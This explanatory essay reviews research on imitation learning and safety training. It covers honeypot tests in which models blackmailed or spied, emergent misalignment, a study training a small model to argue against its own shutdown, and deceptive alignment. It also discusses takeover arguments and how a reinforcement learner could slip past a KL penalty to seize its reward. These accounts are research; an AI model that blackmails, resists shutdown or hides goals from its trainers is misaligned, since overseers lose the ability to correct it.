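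The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness in a small Haiku-class model. Adding varied system prompts and tool descriptions to chat-based reinforcement learning also helped slightly, although the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training should be varied, since developers can't write an example for every situation.

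The researchers list several limits to their work. Most experiments used Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, so the effect of scale is uncertain. The researchers can't fully explain why the methods work, and other companies may get different results. The methods don't replace sound reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but the researchers say this does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere.

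The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* objects to document training, arguing that a capable model will recognise generated documents as fabricated and may come to mistrust the people who made them. A commenter replies that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to this kind of training. The objection is speculative, and it seems weaker for stories presented as fiction than for imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, which Anthropic also used.

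### Tests outside Anthropic

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of stated reasons with the habit of putting answers in a box, which is deliberately trivial and easy to count. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts.

| Training replies | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers after "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
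| Boxed answers after a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| As above, with no log loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

Stating the policy made a large difference, even when training didn't directly reward the box. But a sentence with no relevant content produced about 60% of the gain, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Other filler sentences raised the rate to between 21.5% and 62.5%. Perhaps the model repeats the familiar opening on a new topic and then continues as it did in training. If so, part of the benefit from reasons could come from their form. A fixed sentence about boxes is also much simpler than an ethical argument.

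Their other two experiments are closer to Anthropic's. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals, and separately to argue against its own shutdown. For each trait, they compared replies that included the trait's own rationale with "stripped" replies, which kept the practical recommendation but gave ordinary reasons for it. The original replies and those with a more explicit rationale both produced more concern for animals than the stripped ones. For self-preservation, the most explicit rationale had the strongest effect in 36 simulated conversations. So explanations can spread bad conduct as well as good. The stripped replies still gave reasons, so the experiments show that the kind of reason matters, not that reasons are necessary.

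Training on rationales written by GPT-4.1 instilled both traits more strongly than training on rationales the student wrote itself, but it also lowered the student's score more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the larger Qwen model, mixing the student's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data from the start recovered most of the lost score and kept the target behaviour. Adding those answers afterwards recovered the score but weakened the behaviour.

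In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, on chats. They report that this instilled positive traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data, which is further evidence that demonstrated conduct can carry over. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Conmy took part in both, and neither repeats Anthropic's experiment on Anthropic's models.

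Repeating it with the published scenarios would now be difficult. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication in which four models from three companies all declined to blackmail or spy. The paper's explanation is that the scenarios have been public long enough for developers' training to cover them, so a real test needs harder, less familiar ones. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

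### Narrow bad examples that spread

Bad conduct can also carry over to new situations. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant that writes insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The code was just as insecure in those examples, so the models must have learned from the circumstances in which the assistant wrote it.

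Liu and colleagues list other studies in which models that learned a narrow behavior, such as flattering users or cheating during reinforcement learning, became misaligned more broadly. When Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, the models also made substantially more errors and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories. An assistant trained on the adviser's sympathetic tone could similarly learn to agree with a client who is wrong about her debts.

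Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. OpenAI used rewards to train models on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits, and the models behaved better on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover. The improvement also held up against attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This shows that good traits can spread, but not whether demonstrations alone, without rewards, would spread them as far.

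A common explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite several studies in which internal representations of a "persona" are central to emergent misalignment. Suppose two equally likely characters could have written the adviser's letters. One cares about clients, and the other cares only about avoiding complaints, so they would behave differently if nobody could complain. Both would refuse to help hide assets, so a bare refusal leaves the odds at 1 to 1. But if the caring character is three times as likely to explain how hidden assets could harm the client, five refusals with that explanation move the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in its favor.

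This is only a simplified picture of why small details in the examples can matter, since real training doesn't calculate odds over two distinct characters. It fits the insecure code, which is strong evidence of a malicious author when nobody asked for it and weak evidence when someone did. It also suggests why the advice data could affect an agent's conduct, since the same character would presumably give the advice and take the action. It is less useful for prediction because it doesn't specify which characters a model has learned or which traits go together in them.

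### Predicting what a lesson will change

Liu and colleagues tried to make such predictions before any fine-tuning, and had more success with a model's internal activations than with the plain meaning of each value. They measured each effect as the share of the possible change. If a model follows a value in a fraction a of test scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

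Suppose the charity's assistant is candid in 60% of difficult cases. If training on prudence raises that to 80%, the effect on candour is 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If candour instead falls to 45%, the effect is −0.25, because it has lost a quarter of its starting rate.

To represent a value, the researchers had the model process replies that support it and replies that oppose it, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference. They counted two values as similar if these differences pointed in similar directions. A separate test that compared only the wording of such replies also did much better than comparing definitions. Examples of a value in use therefore contain useful information that its definition lacks.

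No symmetric measure of similarity could predict perfectly, because prudence may affect candour more than candour affects prudence. Liu and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89, well above the 0.45 they achieved, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. The charity could use the method to decide which side effects to test for first, but it would still need to run all the tests.

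They also found it useful for choosing sets of values. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted an earlier message in which the assistant had acted against its values and checked whether it would return to them. Models recovered more often when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' definitions had a correlation of only 0.12 with recovery, which was not statistically significant. Like Qi and colleagues' work, this concerns recovery from a bad start, but the training used preference comparisons. We also don't know how far a charity should go in choosing compatible values, since an adviser may need both candour and tact precisely because they conflict.

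### Testing on requirements the model hasn't seen

Showing that a model generalises well requires a test that can detect it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose Aligned-PAC learning. This framework extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how success on sampled examples carries over to new ones, by sampling requirements as well as examples.

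Imitation can be a poor target. A self-driving car that copies people will roll through stop signs, as many people do. Average log loss also gives little weight to rare hazards. Suppose one client in a thousand is about to miss a court deadline. Assistant A copies the adviser perfectly in ordinary letters but gives the right warning only half the time in these urgent cases. Assistant B always gives the warning, but its phrasing is slightly off, which adds an excess loss of 0.01 on each ordinary letter. A's average excess loss is 0.001 × ln 2, or about 0.0007, and B's is about 0.01, so log loss favours A by a wide margin.

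Aligned-PAC learning replaces the single average with many separate requirements. Each has three parts: a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. One requirement might count omitted warnings among clients with a hearing this month, and allow at most 2%. If 𝒯 is the distribution from which requirements come, the aim is to find a model h that minimises

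P( average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ ),

where the probability is over requirements drawn from 𝒯. This is the chance that the model fails a randomly chosen requirement. Once A's ordinary letters are good enough, improving them further can't make up for missed deadlines.

To check a finished model, the charity would draw new requirements and test it on fresh examples of each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1, it needs about

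2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each.

For ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 replies. If the model misses more than 5% of all possible requirements by a margin of over 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. A good model may still fail one of them by bad luck. Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes more tests, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² in the worst case.

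These guarantees place no limit on how complicated the model is, but they require the charity to fix the model before testing it. If the charity uses the results to choose between models, it needs another independent test. Kutasov and colleagues describe the honeypots in Anthropic's experiments as held out from training, and the advice data was very different from the honeypots. But they also compared many versions of their datasets by honeypot score, so selection may account for some of the best result. It probably doesn't account for most of the drop from 22% to about 1%, because the drop is so large, and the broader assessment provides a second check.

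Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method. It gives every training requirement equal weight at first, trains a model on the weighted average loss, and tests it on fresh examples. It then raises the weight of requirements the model did badly on and trains again. After many rounds, it keeps all the models and picks one at random for each use. Under two assumptions, this combination meets every training requirement on average:

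- Some single model can meet almost every requirement with room to spare.
- Whatever the weights, ordinary training comes close to the best possible weighted average.

The first assumption fails if the requirements conflict, or if meeting one takes knowledge the model doesn't have. The second is optimistic for large networks. The proven bound on the number of rounds can also be very large. With 120 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 left after allowing for imperfect training, the bound is about 25,000 training runs, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

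The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must learn from before it will probably satisfy new ones. Anthropic's experiments address a similar question empirically. The guarantees also depend on who writes the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose some and search for gaps, but it might share the trained model's blind spots. If nobody thinks to include a requirement about hiding assets, the assistant can pass all 120 tests and still draft the plan.

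## Whether imitating humans stays safe as models grow more capable

An assistant that drafts a plan for hiding assets does limited harm, because a dishonest adviser could have done the same. Some researchers worry that far more capable imitators might develop their own goals and gain the power to pursue them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from three premises that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction.

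1. An advanced learner whose task is to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did.
3. A learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation, and easy to tell apart from any human.

The claim is narrow, since it doesn't cover fraud or bad advice. It depends mostly on the first premise, and a low average loss isn't enough to establish that premise, because even disastrous errors barely affect the average if they are rare.

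Random errors alone wouldn't produce a takeover, however. If a takeover required 100 unusual steps in a row, and the model took each by accident one time in 100, the chance of the whole sequence would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. Something would have to coordinate the errors. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, most of them about how that could happen.

### Planners inside the predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence will find routes to its goals that its designers didn't have in mind. Good prediction can require decisions about what to think about next. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement of Yudkowsky's case against predictors, the part of the model that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Control over humanity and its resources would help with almost any goal, so on this argument a capable enough part would seek that control.

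They reply that a planner needs some picture of what its actions do. This planner's actions only determine which calculation the computer runs next, and in the simplest picture that fits its experience, their effects end when the prediction comes out. In a more elaborate picture, the computer is on Earth, and an odd calculation might affect the outside world through a hardware flaw. The planner may know a lot about Earth, because it has to predict people, but it has never observed its actions changing anything there. The elaborate picture explains nothing more than the simple one, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has no reason to adopt it.

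This argument is convincing for a model that only predicts. In ordinary SFT, training compares the model's predictions with recorded tokens, and the predictions affect nothing else. But once the charity gives its assistant a browser and an email account, the assistant can see from its input that what it writes changes the world. It is then no longer only predicting, and its safety depends on whether any part of it has a goal that power would help it achieve.

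In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky made the related point that a model able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter take the worry to be that this reasoning would reveal how useful it is to control people. They answer that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, so predicting it doesn't require a planner that considers every possible means. They add that a planning routine only returns a plan. If it works out how someone could manufacture computers by sending emails, the plan has no effect until something sends those emails.

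An assistant with an email account supplies that missing step, so the argument that imitation is safe for agents has to rely on the limits of human planning. That argument probably holds as long as training rewards only resemblance to people, because a letter that manipulated a creditor with superhuman cunning would be a poor prediction of what the adviser would write.

The longest of the six arguments applies Hubinger and colleagues' (2019) idea of deceptive alignment to imitators. It supposes that part of the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. That part imitates people so that training doesn't change its parameters, then pursues its goal after deployment. Such a network fits the demonstrations as well as one without such a goal, so the log loss can't distinguish them. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger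 and colleagues claim only that deceptive alignment might happen.

They give two further reasons for doubt. First, the hidden planner would need to believe that it lives in a lasting world and that its present choices affect its future parameters, and predicting people well requires neither belief. Second, the planner would be useless during training, because another part of the network would have to predict humans while the planner approved the result every time. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes" and reuse its parameters to improve the predictions.

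Both reasons seem weaker for language models. The web contains many descriptions of how developers train and deploy neural networks, so a model can learn these facts by predicting text, although knowing them doesn't give it a goal. And if the planner approves every prediction, small changes to the planner's parameters may not affect the output. There would then be no training pressure on those parameters unless using them for something else lowered the loss. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this part of their argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

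### Wrong explanations of the demonstrations

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that imitation could be dangerous even if the model contains no hidden deceiver. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to that planning, though probably not an exact copy. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the model may learn her way of planning without that limit. Planning indefinitely far ahead would give it more reason to gather power.

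Cohen and Hutter answer a slightly different version of the objection, in which "achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that no human has ever acted optimally, if that includes taking over the world to ensure success, and that a model capable of doing so could surely distinguish human behavior from optimal behavior. They add that explaining most of the data by human planning and a few special contexts by optimal planning would be needlessly complicated.

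This reply only partly covers Krueger's example. The demonstrations are evidence against an unlimited planner whenever one would have acted differently from the adviser. Her file contains such evidence, because she goes home with letters unfinished and doesn't lie to creditors to get better terms. But a planner with little power may have no better option than to behave as she does. A limited and an unlimited planner could leave the same file if they differ only in how they would use opportunities that never arose. This resembles the ambiguity about goals that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

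Christiano (2016) proposed a stranger explanation of the data, though he considers it only possibly correct for the AI systems people will build. A very thorough predictor evaluates many possible worlds that could have produced its observations. Some might contain intelligent beings who suspect that a predictor is simulating them. These beings could broadcast data that matches human behaviour, so that the predictor assigns their world a high probability, and then insert well-timed "mistakes" that serve their own interests in our world.

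Cohen and Hutter object that the beings in this hypothesis are unnecessary. The beings have to select our world from among many important and exploitable ones, but a simpler hypothesis can specify the data from the same range of worlds directly. If leaving out the beings shortens the description by 50 bits, a predictor that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would favour the simpler one by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

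The beings might not add length, because simple physical laws that give rise to them might be the shortest way to define "important and exploitable". Participants in a later forum discussion, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, also disagree about computing power. One holds that the argument works only if understanding such a predictor well enough to control it takes much less computing power than running it. Another replies that such gaps are common. Either way, a real network has limited computation for each token and is very unlikely to simulate a civilisation with it, so the argument matters least for present models.

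Branwen (2022) wrote a story in which a model comes to treat its recent text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues it. He considers this unlikely but plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authorship explains the training data better, so the model would adopt such a story only if someone deliberately set it up. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who could describe a takeover of a fictional world but couldn't write a plan that would work in the real one.

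That is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't cover harms that an author knows how to cause, such as blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues attributed blackmail by models partly to the models continuing a dramatic story.

### What people would do with far more power

When Grilo (2024) shared a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper on a discussion forum, a reader agreed with the conclusion but objected to the argument for it. No human has gained total control over humanity, but none has been able to, so we can't tell from history whether people lacked the wish or only the means. We also have no data on what someone would do with vastly greater power.

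The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Many people would probably take enormous power if they could get it, but few would let their own families die. An imitator that became a tyrant would still be consistent with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, but it would not be safe. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an earlier forum post, raises the same worry about people in extreme circumstances, and so about imitations of them.

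People usually gain power gradually, among others who can resist them, and imitators may too. This makes sudden tyranny less likely, but an imitator could still end up in circumstances no human has faced. For example, the charity could run 10,000 copies of its assistant at many times human speed. The adviser's letters don't show how she would behave as one of 10,000 copies of herself, so even a perfect fit to them would leave that unknown.

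The reader on the forum thought imitators are probably safe because they won't become powerful enough to be dangerous. This argument differs from Cohen and Hutter's and is less reassuring, because developers want models to become more capable.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

An imitator that stays within human limits is also less useful. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) thought imitation could not easily surpass the demonstrator. They proposed learning a reward function from the user and optimising it with reinforcement learning. People can often recognise a better result than they could produce, so a model trained on a learned reward can exceed human performance.

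A model that imitates an expert can still outperform her when her errors are scattered. Suppose a letter involves ten decisions, and the adviser gets each one right 80% of the time, and her slips don't affect later decisions. Only 11% of her letters are entirely right. A model that learns her probabilities exactly and always picks the most probable option gets every decision right. In Sriraman and colleagues' addition experiment, students did far better than their noisy teacher, but only when the teacher commented on text the students had written.

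Combining several experts can also help. If one adviser answers the bankruptcy questions and another answers the housing questions, a model that learns from both can do better than either adviser across both subjects. But if ten advisers split the questions at random and only one understands bankruptcy, most of the bankruptcy answers may well be wrong. Imitation also doesn't correct a mistake that every adviser makes, or supply an idea that none of them has had.

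*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) explores a way to get better work from a predictive model. Developers would describe a situation in which capable people could have done the work, then have the model predict the result. The charity might ask for the report that 100 good advisers would produce after a year on one case. No demonstration shows such a report, so the prediction is an extrapolation. If the charity asks for a report too good for people to have written, the model may also predict the work of an advanced AI with unknown aims, so the proposal tries to keep the model predicting humans.

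### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The dispute so far is about what an imitator will do when the demonstrations leave several possibilities open. Another approach is to build an imitator that detects this ambiguity and queries the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for environments that never restart, where it can't, for instance, retry a conversation after a client leaves in anger. At each step, the learner does the following.

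1. It gives every candidate policy for the expert a weight, based on a prior belief and on how well the policy predicts the choices she has made herself.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight. A candidate joins the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives, and acts with those probabilities.
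4. These minimums can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the expert choose.

Suppose two candidates are in the top set when a client asks about signing a settlement.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Send me the agreement" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Yes, sign" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it to the adviser | – | – | 0.2 |

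The assistant never says "Yes, sign" here, because under one of the serious candidate policies the adviser wouldn't say it. If the true policy is in the top set, the assistant is never more likely than the adviser to choose any action itself, so it has zero probability of choosing an action she would never take.

The true policy stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of that policy. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most

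s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, the learner asks less and less often. The theory also limits bad events. Suppose an event would have had probability p within t steps if the expert had made every choice. Write K = t²s and z = (K/p)^(1/3)/3. The probability that the event happens under the learner while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

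K / (27 · [ln(z / ln(1 + z))]³).

This limit tends to zero as p does, so it gives some protection however bad the event is, whereas Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the total reward to be bounded. But the limit shrinks extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, s is about 5 × 10¹⁹, and even for a single step the limit falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10 to the power of −1.6 million. In practice, it gives strong protection only against things the expert would never do.

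Even that protection depends on the true policy staying in the top set, and in this example there is up to a 1% chance that it won't. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires making α 10,000 times smaller, which multiplies the limit on questions by 10¹². Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better result is possible.

Their small simulation went much better than the worst case. An agent for a luxury travel company chose four restaurant features for each of three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times and no client quit. Clients made requests on about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

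The theorems require the expert to be among the candidates, which was certain in the simulation but might not be true of a real adviser. If all the candidates are wrong in the same way, they can predict the same bad action, and the learner won't ask a question. Someone also has to be available to answer the questions it does ask. The learner copes with new kinds of clients because the theory doesn't assume that future situations resemble past ones.

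### An imitator that stops

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider a learner that can't ask but can give up. It has full demonstrations from one environment, but its records from a new environment show only the situations the same expert encountered, not her actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows what a driver saw but not how she steered. Similarly, the charity might have client files from a second office that lack the adviser's replies.

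For a deterministic expert, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works in four steps.

1. It keeps every policy that matches all the full demonstrations.
2. It picks one of these policies to act.
3. It uses the records from the new environment to choose a small set of the other surviving policies as validators.
4. It runs the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stops.

If every surviving policy served as a validator, the assistant might stop at almost anything, but a small set is enough. Suppose 20 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, with one called the challenger and the other 19 the validators. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 20. By a theorem from game theory, it follows that there is a method of choosing validators that works, on average, against every surviving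 policy, including the expert's own. The acting policy will therefore usually stop before it does something the expert wouldn't.

Goel and colleagues bound both how often the learner stops in the old environment and its regret before stopping in the new one, given n records from each environment and a small total cost for each run. Both are at most of the order √(log|Π|/n), whatever the horizon. With a million candidate policies (|Π|), a bound of 0.1 takes about 1,400 records from each environment and a bound of 0.01 about 140,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary cloning has no bound on its regret in the new environment.

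This would help with the question about hiding assets. One surviving policy declines and another drafts the plan, so the assistant stops if one is acting while the other is a validator. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the assistant stops in the new environment, and on a public website it might stop for most visitors. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that occurs after a stop. The charity would still need a person to take over, because abandoning a letter is harmless but abandoning a client the day before a court deadline is not.

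### Why a KL penalty may not restrain a reinforcement learner

Developers who want more than imitation often start with an imitator and improve it with reinforcement learning. To keep the result from straying too far, they subtract β times the KL divergence from the imitator, KL(model‖imitator), from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy under this penalty:

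π(y | x) ∝ π_imitator(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Training can make behaviour that is unlikely in the imitator common, though anything the imitator would never do keeps a probability of zero. Suppose the imitator behaves in some odd way once in 10,000 replies, and the odd behaviour gets a reward of 1 while everything else gets 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odds of the odd behaviour by about 22,000, so the trained model shows it in 69% of replies.

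The penalty therefore protects people only if the imitator gives a tiny probability to everything its demonstrators would never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a good imitator will give some of these actions more than a tiny probability. Good imitation makes KL(expert‖imitator) small, but safety requires KL(model‖expert) to be small. Suppose an expert adviser never threatens a client, while the imitator and the trained model both do so once in 100 replies but otherwise match the expert. The model's divergence from the imitator is zero and the expert's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01, but the model's divergence from the expert is infinite.

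The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the demonstrations, and halves the weight it gives a program for each extra bit of length.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well.
2. Write a longer program that makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
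3. The event has never happened, so both programs fit the demonstrations equally well.
4. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the longer program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
5. Once the event happens, the reinforcement learner can follow the high-reward policy for a total divergence of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

A switch in behavior that takes 100 bits to describe adds about 69 nats of KL divergence, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. More demonstrations barely help, because they only remove the simplest events from those the model has not yet seen, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly. If the highest reward comes from seizing control of the reward itself, the KL penalty might not prevent the model from doing so, even if no demonstrator ever would.

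No real network is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen, Hutter and colleagues looked for a milder version in Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained language model. They had it play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation, then used reinforcement learning to train only the teacher, rewarding positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher had a fixed budget of KL divergence from the original model for each 256-token conversation. A budget of 10 nats is just enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model shows it once in about 22,000 conversations.

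With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral (0.5). The first silences used much of the budget, but once the conversation contained a few of them, the original model also predicted more silence, so further silences used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the teacher behaved similarly but less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts with those of the original model.

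| Budget | Judged better than the original | Judged more complex than the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 15% | 29% |
| 20 nats | 11% | 4% |

Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. They also doubt that a teacher stays silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than its divergence from the imitator suggested.

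The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a reinforcement learner can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour. It doesn't show that the highest rewards generally come from simple behaviour, which the full argument also depends on. The silence was harmless, and the results come from six trained agents based on one fairly old model.

The proposed remedy is to measure the trained model's divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier, which requests help when its candidates disagree. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, as long as her true policy stays in the top set. The model's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the expert, so limiting the first also limits the second. The trained model must sometimes request help too, and the limit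 may restrict useful superhuman behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model.

Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation does not extend to models trained this way. They consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk, and they recommend that regulators treat them differently from imitators. Today's leading language models fall between the two, since they first learn to predict human text and then receive reinforcement learning. SFT alone doesn't make the argument apply if the demonstrator is another model, as Muse Spark was for Meta's smaller one. A student that copies such a teacher perfectly is an imitator, but the behaviour it copies may come as much from the rewards used to train the teacher as from any human.
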